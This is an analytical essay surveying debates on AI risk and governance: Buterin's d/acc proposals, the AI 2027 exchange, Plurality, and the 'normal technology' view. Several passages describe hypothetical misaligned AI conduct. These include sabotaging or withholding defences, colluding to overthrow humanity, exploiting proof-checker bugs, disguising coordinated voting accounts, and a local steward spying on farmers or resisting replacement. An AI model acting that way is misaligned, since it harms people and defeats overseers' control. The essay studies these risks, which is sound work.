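Of the objections to his first essay, Buterin found the one from people in AI safety most compelling. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence arrives three years later, there won't be enough time to build all these defences, so governments also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin accepted that he had made only vague appeals against building risky forms of superintelligence. In the second essay, he therefore asks what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

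Buterin is cautious about regulation, partly because rules quickly become outdated. California's SB-1047, the main AI bill of 2024, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and in newer systems more of the cost was shifting from training to use. His other reason is that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

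His first proposal is to make people legally liable for the harm AI causes. He considers three main groups:

- Users decide what an AI does, so liability gives them a direct reason to be careful. But some are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe.
- Deployers offer AI as a service. They usually have more money, and they influence how safe the system is.
- Developers build the models. Like deployers, they would be hard to hold liable for open-source systems, though Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

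Buterin thinks holding users liable would encourage companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots people drive in science fiction. In his view, a tool that regularly responds to its user should cause a catastrophe only if the user wants one, whereas a self-sustaining AI could go rogue. He does not want developers to be liable for everything, because people should remain free to release things they don't control. If they keep control, he thinks the law can reasonably require them to use some of that control, for example 20%, for public purposes.

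He also suggests a fourth group, the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give organisations worldwide a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. It could also be harsh, since a small hospital might have to pay for failing to stop an attack that defeated much richer organisations.

Liability mainly addresses careless or malicious people, although it also discourages companies from building AI that could escape their control. It is much less useful once an AI has escaped, because courts award damages after the harm, no company could pay for the deaths of millions, and a successful AI takeover would leave nobody to sue. Buterin acknowledges that liability would not reach militaries and other actors above the law.

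His second proposal, which he would support only if he became convinced that liability was too weak, is a worldwide "soft pause". It would cut available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of work under complacency. One way to prepare for a pause is to register AI hardware and verify its location. He also describes a more advanced method:

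1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Once a week, the chip checks for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation.
3. If any of the three signatures is missing, the hardware stops running.
4. The signatures do not refer to particular devices, so the same three authorise every machine in the world. If the bodies withhold them, every machine stops.

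The fourth step is meant to prevent favouritism. Nobody could use these signatures to keep one country's machines running while stopping another's, whereas a law that orders companies to shut down can exempt the army. Buterin contrasts this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the US to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation.

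The pause is meant to counter AI as an actor with its own goals. Buterin writes that a 10- to 100-fold cut in computing power could decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins a fast battle against the humans trying to stop it. The pause would act directly on the machines, unlike antitrust law or the surveillance of citizens.

Because all three signatures are required, a rogue AI that wanted to keep running would have to persuade or deceive all three bodies. But any one body could also halt most of the world's AI by itself, which is a great deal of power for a programme founded on distrust of central control. Nobody could run a dictatorship with only the power to stop AI, but they might use that power for blackmail. The pause also depends on people noticing the danger, and all three bodies would keep signing if a misaligned AI had won everyone's trust.

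Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps. He expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later, and the scheme deliberately exempts laptops. People would have to use the extra time to build more permanent defences. He thinks an AI trying to take over the world would hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other. He proposes cyber, biological and informational defences against these attacks.

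### The reply to *AI 2027*

In July 2025, Buterin applied this argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published in April. In one of its two endings, the US races against China and builds a misaligned superintelligence. By mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the economy. It secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, activates them with a chemical spray, and kills the survivors with drones.

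*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's reply to that scenario and objects to parts of it. Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, but he mostly accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He criticises the scenario for giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. The scenario also has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that if technology is advancing that fast, people should be able to protect themselves much better too.

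Buterin estimates that better air would reduce transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected would reduce it by 3, and modestly strengthening the immune system would reduce it by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, which he says would stop even measles. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so dividing by 18 would bring the number to between about 0.7 and 1. That is barely low enough to stop the spread, if the three effects are independent and nearly everyone has the protection. An engineered disease could spread more easily than measles, but Buterin thinks much stronger defences are possible.

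Buterin is also unusually optimistic about cybersecurity. An attacker with a superintelligent bug finder would discover many bugs at first, but developers with similar tools could find bugs before releasing their code. He expects some bugs to remain where people's intentions are hard to specify or security isn't critical, but not in systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that the copies could write secure code, but it doesn't show that they would write it for their potential victims.

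Buterin wants to counter persuasion with a more fragmented internet and AI that runs on people's own devices and is "explicitly loyal to them". An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would have the help of a slightly less intelligent analyser. If there isn't time to give everyone an analyser, he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

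Buterin says that a war against such an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he does not promise that humans would win. He also says that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized drones. But an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. Here Buterin treats the AI as an actor that weighs risks and benefits and can be deterred, unlike a faulty reactor.

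These defences have to remain outside the AI's control. Buterin wants local authorities, human or AI, to run physical security so that Consensus-1 does not command every police force. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. He also opposes racing to build one aligned AI that dominates the rest, since nobody would have countermeasures if it turned out to be misaligned.

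In 2023, Buterin doubted that several competing AIs could stay in balance. His position has since changed somewhat. He now argues that spreading technology helps maintain a balance of power, and that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. These views are compatible with his earlier doubt, but together they mean that d/acc could fail when people need it most. Perhaps for this reason, he still favours slowing superintelligence and supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

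### Defences that need loyal AI

An air filter removes a virus whether a terrorist or an AI released it. A working vaccine and code proven secure against the attack also protect people regardless of who is attacking or why, so these defences work equally well against AI as a tool, a hazard or an actor. An analyser that warns people about manipulation is different, because it has to interpret messages and report truthfully to its user. If it works against its user, it can do more harm than having no analyser.

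Kokotajlo objects that in the ending of *AI 2027* that Buterin discusses, nobody works out how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The leading American company's AI and its Chinese rival's are both misaligned, so no trustworthy AI of only slightly lower intelligence exists to protect people from the persuader. When Buterin writes "explicitly loyal", he therefore assumes that somebody has already solved a large part of the alignment problem.

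The objection also applies to some defences that don't use AI once they are built. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points out in the comments that AI would be designing all of them. Misaligned AIs could fail to produce a vaccine or filter that threatened their plans, or make a bad version. Having more AI companies would not necessarily help, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

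Sabotage should be easier to catch in some products than in others. People can test an air filter with particles of known size and run clinical trials of a vaccine. A small, simple program can check a mathematical proof even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy. But a proof about code shows only that the code meets its specification. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warns that a superintelligence might exploit bugs in the checker or lead people to misunderstand what it has proved.

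An AI can also sabotage defence by withholding ideas for it. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, thinks the company's employees could detect this. They could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas, ask human experts for 50 of their own, and become suspicious if the AI missed an excellent one. They could then train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replies that people rarely agree on which ideas are best, so the AI could run many impressive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Davidson admits that the company might never run these checks or do the training.

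They also disagree about what would happen if there were several misaligned AIs. Lukas Finnveden, a third researcher in the discussion, thinks the AIs might overthrow humanity together and divide the resources. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't make a deal with humans and expose the others, since legal institutions make human promises more credible. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that humans would offer enough or could always tell which AI was telling the truth.

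Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in Kokotajlo's scenario, that slower progress would leave more time for defence, and that relying on one dominant AI is risky. But he thinks some threats can't be blocked. Society, for example, deals with murder by arresting murderers, because it can't give everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario in which d/acc defeats a misaligned AI that governments trust. Buterin did not reply in the discussion.

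How much time defenders have depends on how far ahead the most advanced AI is. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead might be enough for it to win. Davidson thinks it might not be, because building factories and robots and taking over the world would take years. If Davidson is right, even one company that solved alignment a little late could give Buterin the loyal AI he needs.

### Whether AI favours attackers

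Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, sympathises with d/acc but worries that AI may by its nature work against defence, decentralisation and democracy. He argues that training an AI to manipulate people is straightforward, because a developer can measure whether someone clicked, paid or voted as intended. Training an AI to defend people against manipulation is much harder, because it has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and there is often no clear measure of success.

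Dai makes an economic argument about decentralisation. Companies become harder to run as they grow, partly because employees have different goals and have to pass information to each other. Copies of one AGI could cooperate much more easily, so each AGI could profitably take over a larger part of the economy. The companies or AIs that ended up controlling the economy might then have more power than voters.

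He also fears that AI will speed up science and technology more than philosophy and wisdom. Scientists can check many answers against experiments and use the results to train AI, but there is no comparable way to check an answer about ethics. Society would then face new moral and political problems faster than it learned to handle them.

Buterin does not reply to Dai directly in the two 2025 pieces, but they contain partial answers. His personal analyser is meant to counter AI manipulation, and Community Notes and prediction markets use many people's judgement instead of relying on one AI to decide what is true. None of these removes the difference Dai describes, because the persuader would still be easier to train than the analyser. Buterin also has doubts about keeping rival AIs in balance, which brings him close to Dai's position on decentralisation.

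Dai's argument is strongest for informational defence, where success is hard to define. Formal verification has an unusually clear measure of success, since a proof is either valid or not, so AI may improve quickly at protecting software. But a defence programme that secured computers and left people easy to manipulate would still have a serious weakness, because an attacker could persuade somebody to hand over a password.

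### Who pays for defence

Nielsen admires d/acc but thinks it leaves out how to make defence profitable. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so companies supply too little. He says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that in the long run the world would be better off if they had made ten times the profit. Appealing to developers' values won't fix this, and he asks how society should change the market.

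The 2025 essay partly answers Nielsen, though it does not name him. Liability would give companies a financial reason to buy protection. Buterin also proposes new ways to fund public goods, including deep funding, in which jurors answer small questions such as whether project A or B contributed more to a result, and by how much. Competing AI models fill in the many comparisons the jurors have no time to make, and the system combines the models in whatever way best fits the jurors' answers.

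Deep funding uses AI without requiring full trust in it. Jurors answer a random sample of questions, so a model that consistently favoured its owner's projects would give answers that differed from theirs and lose influence. This check works because people can judge the sample themselves, and it would be much less reliable for questions on which a superintelligence far surpassed the jurors' knowledge.

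Buterin's essay has prompted some private funding. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast, reports that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the essay. Such funding may help with products that individual customers will buy, but it doesn't solve the problem for clean air in public buildings or for free software that everyone depends on.

Nielsen worries mainly about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if none exist. If they do, he calls it a good start but sees no way to govern them except by remaining ignorant of how to make them. Faster research, even into defence, could lead someone to discover one.

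Buterin's answer to a vulnerable world is to strengthen the defences of potential victims, but this works against a weapon only if a defence exists and people can deploy it in time. Demski suspects that a superintelligence would find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of, and defenders can't prepare specifically for an attack they haven't imagined.

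## Weyl and Tang's Plurality: AI as a means of human cooperation

While Buterin's programme would make people harder to attack, Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang hope to make people better at working together, including with those they disagree with. In *Plurality* (2024), Weyl and Tang look for a path between "techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance", drawing heavily on Tang's work as a minister in Taiwan. Volunteers, including Buterin, helped write the book in public on the website GitHub.

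Weyl had already defined pluralism in RadicalxChange's *Why I Am a Pluralist* as a philosophy that helps diverse groups both flourish and cooperate with each other. Cooperation is the harder part. Two religious communities that leave each other alone are tolerant, but Weyl and Tang want technology that would help them run a school together. In the chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, they call this "collaboration across diversity" and let the communities decide what counts as a gain from it.

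### Technocracy and Libertarianism

*A Widening Gulf*, another chapter, borrows Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor and argues that information technology is narrowing it from both sides. "Anti-social" threats come from technologies such as social media and cryptocurrencies, which can deepen polarisation and put financial markets beyond the reach of the law. "Centralizing" threats come from technologies such as machine learning, which make surveillance easier and let a few engineers set rules for billions of people. The two kinds of threat roughly match anarchy and tyranny, although many of the anti-social harms, such as loneliness and insecure work, fall well short of catastrophe.

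The two kinds of threat can reinforce each other. Authoritarian governments use the chaos of social media to divide democracies, and large platforms use AI to hold people's attention, which often spreads misinformation. But Weyl and Tang note that disruptive technology can help democracy in countries where the state is fragile or authoritarian, as when young Nigerians used social media and cryptocurrency in the #EndSARS protests of 2020.

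Weyl and Tang see two ideologies behind the technologies, and shorten their names from the computer game *Civilization VI*. Supporters of the first, Technocracy, expect AI to make material goods cheap and abundant. They usually want governments to redistribute the wealth through a universal basic income, since it may otherwise go to the few who control the AI. They also worry that AI will escape human control, so they favour strong and often centralised control over access to it. Weyl and Tang's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the Chinese government's AI plan.

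Libertarians expect cryptography and computer networks to replace politics. People would trade in markets that governments couldn't regulate, and might use digital currencies or live in floating cities. Weyl and Tang name the investor Peter Thiel as libertarianism's central intellectual leader.

Weyl and Tang argue that both ideologies have failed. In their account, Technocracy has dominated technology and Libertarianism economic policy for about half a century. US productivity grew about half as fast in this period as in the decades before, and inequality rose sharply. But they also write that the period's most important inventions, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, came from a different tradition that helped people create and communicate. If so, Technocracy can hardly have dominated technology throughout. Their own chart of how often books mention AI shows a peak in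 the late 1980s, then a long decline until the mid-2010s.

The label "Technocracy" also covers people with very different aims. Weyl and Tang call Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* perhaps the purest expression of Technocracy. The global surveillance system he described fits the label, but he stopped short of recommending it.

Under anti-social threats, Weyl and Tang list misaligned AI with bioweapons among the "more direct weapons" that a divided society would struggle to act against. Under Technocracy, they include the fear of losing control of AI among the reasons people give for centralising power. The two points are consistent, because people can use a real danger as an excuse. Weyl and Tang also complain that democratic governments have barely begun to plan for AI that rapidly improves itself. Calling misaligned AI a weapon leaves it unclear who is using it, since it might act without anyone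 directing it, whereas a bioweapon has a user whose motives explain the attack.

In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, a review of the book, Buterin (2024) points out that Weyl wants to avoid stagnation as well as conflict and centralisation. Existing democracies risk stagnating if they stay as they are, and may then lose to one of the two ideologies. So Weyl and Tang want a third line of research, which they call digital democracy or Plurality, rather than a compromise between AI and cryptography.

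### The player inside the machine

Three years before the book, Weyl set out his objections to the idea of AI as a separate mind in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with six co-authors. The paper criticises "actually existing AI", its term for a programme, pursued by companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, to build autonomous systems that outperform people. The paper objects to neural networks only when they are used for this purpose.

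The paper opens with a quotation from Edgar Allan Poe about the Automaton, a famous chess-playing machine. A person hidden inside chose the moves, but many clever people in the 1830s believed that the machine worked without any human help.

Siddarth and colleagues think AI is misleading in a similar way. They argue that AI depends on human contributions, including those of people whom AI companies rarely mention. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes translators whose work supplies the examples that make automatic translation possible.

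Second, calling the result an autonomous intelligence hides these people and the engineers who decide how the system operates and whom it serves. Third, hiding them gives more money and power to the system's owners. Lanier compares this to telling workers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are building it for an elite. The translators think they are helping "the AI", but whoever runs the computers collects the profits.

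Siddarth and colleagues also argue that the way companies measure success puts very few people in control of a great deal of money. A system that is supposed to be intelligent by itself looks more impressive when more resources go into the machine and fewer people seem to be involved. In their most extreme example, Microsoft invested $1 billion in a year through OpenAI to develop the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. They estimate that investment per employee was roughly the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

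Weyl and Tang take the Soviet comparison seriously and rewrite OpenAI's mission statement as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit everyone. They expect such planning to fail for the same reason Soviet planning did. Soviet planners never knew enough about local conditions to carry out their plans, so in practice other people made many of the decisions.

The first two steps are fairly convincing, but the third is overstated. How people describe AI may help companies avoid paying contributors, but it is only one source of the companies' power. A company that owned most of the world's computing capacity would be almost as powerful if everyone described its product as a summary of human writing. Giving people credit also doesn't necessarily give them power. Wikipedia, which Siddarth and colleagues praise, shows who made every edit, and AI companies can still train on it without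 paying the editors.

### What follows about AI's goals

Even if all three steps are right, they do not show that AI can't pursue goals of its own. The first step explains where an AI system's abilities come from, but people also get their language, skills and many of their aims from others. Weyl and Tang emphasise this themselves. Buterin explains that they rely on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought people form their identities and goals through the groups they belong to. Yet children grow up to want things that neither their parents nor their teachers wanted, so an AI made from human contributions might also acquire new goals.

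The first step would show that an AI system is a tool if it established that people make every decision while the system is running, as the person hidden inside the Automaton did. But no person chooses a modern chess program's moves, although engineers wrote the program and it may have learned from human games.

Many AI systems also need people to maintain them and supply their electricity. This dependence limits how long an AI could act against everyone's wishes, but it doesn't limit what the AI might try to do.

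The other two steps concern how people describe AI and who benefits. Both could be true even if AI is dangerous. Similarly, a shipping company that blames the weather for accidents caused by overworked crews is avoiding responsibility, even though storms are also a real danger to ships.

Siddarth and colleagues also make an argument that bears more directly on AI's capabilities. They think intelligence is social, not a property of isolated individuals. Early humans with modern bodies made very slow progress with stone tools when they lacked institutions for sharing and preserving knowledge. The argument also has a computational basis. Writing down a student's preferences over all possible course schedules for one semester could take more storage than all the computers on Earth have. Most real problems are harder than choosing courses, so a system that can get help from others will usually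 do better than one that works alone.

This is a good reason to doubt that a single isolated machine could outthink a whole civilisation. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI connected to the internet could, because that AI could work with people and with copies of itself. Needing others also does not make someone loyal to them. Con artists, for example, depend heavily on social contact and use it to cheat people.

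A related dispute is whether intelligence is one general ability or many different ones. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), realists often look for universal ways to align AI systems, while pluralists prefer methods suited to particular cultures and tasks. Pluralists also tend to treat AI's persistent failures as signs that it works differently from human thought. They may be right, but a system can think differently from people and still steer towards an outcome, as chess programs already do.

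Siddarth and colleagues do not claim that autonomous AI would be harmless. They think Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people or machines optimise for it, applies mainly to systems that pursue ambitious goals autonomously with few time limits or social constraints. Their example is Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns everything it can into them. They criticise AI companies for trying to build powerful autonomous systems while warning that such systems could be catastrophic.

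Autonomy can be both a myth and a danger because the word has two meanings here: independence from human work, which no AI has, and acting without anyone checking, which an AI can do. A self-driving car relies on maps and training data that people made, but it brakes without anyone's approval. Only the second kind of autonomy matters for misaligned AI, and Siddarth and colleagues accept that engineers might achieve it.

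They also blame some present harms on how AI systems pursue their objectives, not just on greed. Social media companies optimise for clicks and time on the site because these are easy to measure. But these measures correlate poorly with things a profit-seeking company should care about, like whether customers are satisfied and plan to return. Like Acemoglu, Weyl and Tang treat AI as a hazard as well as a tool.

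Some people who worry about AI as an actor have welcomed the paper's proposals. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) presents them as one route to a good future without highly agentic AI. The papers can recommend similar designs for different reasons. Siddarth and colleagues think autonomy is a poor way to create value and concentrates power, while *AI Systems of Concern* treats agency itself as part of the danger.

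### Building AI that complements people

Siddarth and colleagues want AI to add to what people can do. They praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the predictions help medical researchers do work that computers can't do alone.

Siddarth and colleagues think machines that roughly match people at a task are the worst choice economically. A machine that is much worse than a person replaces hardly anyone. One that is much better has already replaced people in that task, so improving it further brings mostly benefits. In between, a small improvement can put many people out of work while making production only slightly cheaper. If they are right, aiming for human-level AI directs research to the point where it harms workers most for the least gain. The argument assumes that displaced workers can't easily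 find equally good jobs, which they defend by pointing to well-known imperfections in labour markets.

But the argument gives companies no reason to stop at human level. A system that passes quickly through the harmful range and keeps improving would score well by this test but would also be harder to control.

Siddarth and colleagues group AI safety research with AI ethics and regulation as efforts to reduce the harm from autonomous AI. They value this work but compare it to diversifying the aristocracy in France before the Revolution, which would have left the basic injustice in place. They think it could even do harm if it made the whole programme of building autonomous AI look respectable. Nielsen has a similar worry about alignment research. Despite both objections, such research could still be necessary if companies build autonomous systems anyway.

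Siddarth and colleagues note that some safety proposals already move toward their view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, wants AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. Siddarth and colleagues reply that a machine that has to keep asking isn't very autonomous. They would go further and let people be uncertain too, and work out what they want by talking to one another.

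A tool can also go from complementing people to replacing them without being redesigned. Siddarth and colleagues mention OpenAI's work on Copilot, an AI "pair programmer", as a move away from autonomy. Copilot complements a programmer who reads and corrects its suggestions, but if the programmer starts accepting them all unread, Copilot is making the decisions.

### Taxis, Uber and Polis

In 2014, protesters in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied the parliament for weeks over a trade deal with Beijing that they considered opaque. By Tang's account, public trust in the government had fallen to 9%. Tang belonged to a group of civic hackers called gov zero, who built improved versions of official websites. People could reach these versions by changing an "o" in the government's web address to a zero. Some became so popular that ministries adopted the code for their own sites.

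Taiwan later used a program called Polis to discuss how to regulate ride-hailing companies like Uber. As Buterin describes it, people submit short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. The software puts people who vote alike into groups, then highlights the statements that get the most support in every group.

This can give a different result from an ordinary vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 people support Uber and 200 support the taxi drivers. A proposal to abolish taxi licences wins 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, or 73% overall. A proposal to require every driver to carry insurance wins 70% of each group, and so 70% overall. An ordinary vote would put the first proposal ahead, but a system that ranks proposals by agreement across groups would put the second ahead.

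On ordinary social media, people often gain attention by provoking the other side, whereas on Polis they have to write something their opponents can also accept. Polis is a good example of AI, broadly understood, as a tool of deliberation. The software finds patterns among thousands of votes that no moderator could easily see, but people write the statements and the government remains responsible for the law.

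The case is weaker evidence about larger conflicts. Taxi drivers and Uber passengers disagreed about rules and money, and compromises were available. Groups with incompatible religious views may find few statements they all support, and those may be too vague to be useful. People who join an online discussion may also differ from those who stay away.

The case also does not test what happens when the software has goals of its own. Polis mostly counts and sorts, and anyone with the voting data can repeat the calculation. If a language model summarised the arguments instead, it could leave out inconvenient ones or word a compromise to favour one side. Participants might not notice, because most would know the discussion only through the summary. A success with Polis is therefore weak evidence that people could safely rely on a much more capable AI to help them deliberate.

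Message Checker, a Taiwanese scam-detection app that Buterin also discusses in connection with d/acc, deals with part of this problem. When Google announced that Android would analyse phone calls for signs of fraud, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, warned that it could lead to more oppressive uses. With Message Checker, users decide which filters to turn on. Buterin would like an open market in filters, so that people could reject one that censored political views without losing their protection against fraud. Being able to choose filters is a good defence against a company that people distrust, but it helps less when a filter works badly in ways nobody can see.

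### Who counts as independent

Buterin is sympathetic to Plurality. He invented quadratic funding with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, and he is quoted in Plurality's *Endorsements*, along with Acemoglu, Lanier and Tristan Harris. Several of the best-known writers on tyranny and anarchy therefore know and recommend each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same views separately.

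His main reservation is about voting. Weyl and Tang want votes to count for more when the voters are independent of one another. If 10,000 people each vote at random, most of their votes cancel out and the winning side is typically ahead by around 100, whereas one person who controls 10,000 votes is always ahead by 10,000. Weyl and Tang would therefore count independent votes in full but give a perfectly coordinated bloc only the square root of its number, so the person with 10,000 votes would have the weight of 100.

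Buterin asks how anyone would know who is independent. For centuries, political groups have pretended to be unconnected. If the system judged people's independence by their social media posts, they would write posts to appear more independent or have bots write them.

He suggests using the votes themselves. Each pair of voters gets one vote, which they divide among the issues they agree on. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes on one proposal, while David and Eve vote no. Yes would normally win by three votes to two. But David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their whole vote goes to this issue. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, so their three pairs spread their votes widely and contribute only 11/12 of a vote in total, which means No wins narrowly.

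Buterin admits his method is not ideal. In the version for funding projects, the money an attacker can extract grows with the square of the number of accounts, so ten times as many accounts could bring in a hundred times as much. He considers the best design an open research problem. He once hoped to find a provably optimal form of governance but concluded that this was mathematically impossible. He also thinks formal rules account for only about 20% of whether governance succeeds, and the rest depends on how people communicate before they vote.

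AI makes this problem more urgent because it can produce large numbers of convincing fake people. In Buterin's examples, somebody is behind the accounts, so AI would be a tool. But the mechanism reduces the influence of accounts that vote the same way, whether a person, a company or a misaligned AI controls them. An AI that planned carefully might have its accounts vote differently on unimportant issues to make them look independent, but it would then have fewer votes left for what it wanted.

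### Stewards with a small territory

Some of Weyl and Tang's programme has continued at Microsoft. Microsoft Research's *Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory* argues that the world invests enormously in more capable AI and very little in the institutions that society needs to absorb it, which it calls the "missing half" of the work. The focus is still mainly on how people respond to AI, and these institutions would be useful whether or not AI had goals of its own.

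Tang's more recent work on civic AI gives AI a larger role. Its design principles, called the "6-Pack of Care", draw on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and people's needs instead of universal rules. Tang imagines many local AI stewards instead of one superintelligence that looks after everybody. They are called *kami*, after the Shinto spirits of particular places, and each would serve specific relationships and have no wider goals. Tang explicitly contrasts them with AI that tries to maximise something everywhere, like the paperclip maximizer.

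A *kami* is closer to being an actor than Polis is. Suppose a village uses one to help share irrigation water fairly. If it detects that a farm is short of water and arranges a swap with a neighbour, its choices help explain what happens. But people have set its goal and limited its responsibilities, so it is an actor in the way a good caretaker is. In the three years between *How AI Fails Us* and *Plurality*, Weyl and his co-authors mostly argued against treating AI as a separate agent. Tang now accepts something like an agent and asks what kind it should be.

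The main safeguard is that each AI has a small job. A steward whose only goal is to look after one village's water has no reason to seek the whole world's resources, and its neighbours may notice problems that a distant regulator would miss. Tang also wants many different kinds of AI, so that one flaw is less likely to affect them all, just as a disease that can destroy a monoculture usually kills only part of a varied garden.

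Both safeguards have limits. A steward with a small goal can still pursue it in ways nobody authorised. It might read farmers' private messages to find out who was taking too much water, or resist being replaced so that it could keep pursuing its goal. Giving it a narrow purpose makes such behaviour less rewarding, but somebody still has to train it to respect its limits and check that the training worked, even if the system is called local.

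The stewards could also seem more diverse than they are. Ten thousand villages might each have a steward with its own name and duties, but all the stewards might run on one company's model. By Weyl and Tang's own reasoning about votes, they would then count as a coordinated bloc. Real diversity would require different training data and methods, and probably different developers, which would cost much more than copying one model.

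Tang is interested in bounded AI but also takes the larger danger seriously. In 2023, while still a minister, Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't say how extinction would happen, so someone could sign it out of concern about terrorists using AI to make a virus. But together with the warnings about maximising AI, Tang's signature suggests that Tang doesn't think AI can only ever be a tool.

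Local stewards could make a society less dependent on one powerful AI, but they would not stop a company elsewhere from building one. Weyl and Tang hope that better cooperation would help people agree to prevent this. Companies and governments with far more at stake than taxi drivers would have to agree, and they would have to do so before the AI was powerful enough to influence the discussion.

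## Whether AI systems are only instruments: the arguments and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Acemoglu, Weyl and Tang mostly attribute AI's harms to the motives of its owners, while Buterin thinks AI could come to act for itself. For years both sides had to rely largely on thought experiments. By the autumn of 2026 they also had controlled experiments and several real incidents to argue about.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most thorough case for the instrument view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable and expect serious disruption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, because they did not want "normal" to make adapting to AI sound easy.

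### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual story about losing control into two steps. Greater capability first gives AI systems power, and that power then lets them escape human control. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather let AI become very capable but limit its power.

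They think this is feasible because AI will not be much more capable than people using AI. A chess computer gains almost nothing from a human partner because chess rewards fast calculation, which most work does not. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people stay in charge of the plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more for control. If it is right, a superintelligence could not escape human control just by talking people into it, which Buterin fears it could. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that persuasion tests usually ask people to change a belief or give a £20 bonus to charity. Such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk an engineer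 into something dangerous.

A company could rely on the model to behave well, or have a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor give both approaches a very limited role. The model may lack the information to judge what is safe, and a person who has to approve thousands of actions will end up approving them unread. They prefer methods that other industries already use:

- Cybersecurity has the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.
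- Safety engineers build circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit.
- Software designers can make actions reversible, so that people can undo a mistake.

They expect companies to adopt such controls mostly because badly controlled AI is bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and left the market. They admit that social media went differently. When a car crashes, people know which company to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms cause. An AI agent that broke rules to get results might be more like social media, because its owner would see the results but might never learn that it had broken rules.

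### Misuse and the cost of preventing it

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people misusing AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they think training models to refuse harmful requests will never be enough. They would rather improve email filters and web browsers, which stop fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Nielsen gives another reason not to depend on models to refuse, which is that the biologist Kevin Esvelt modified an open model for a few hundred dollars to make it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

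They worry most about harms short of catastrophe, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These harms come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, and AI amplifies existing problems.

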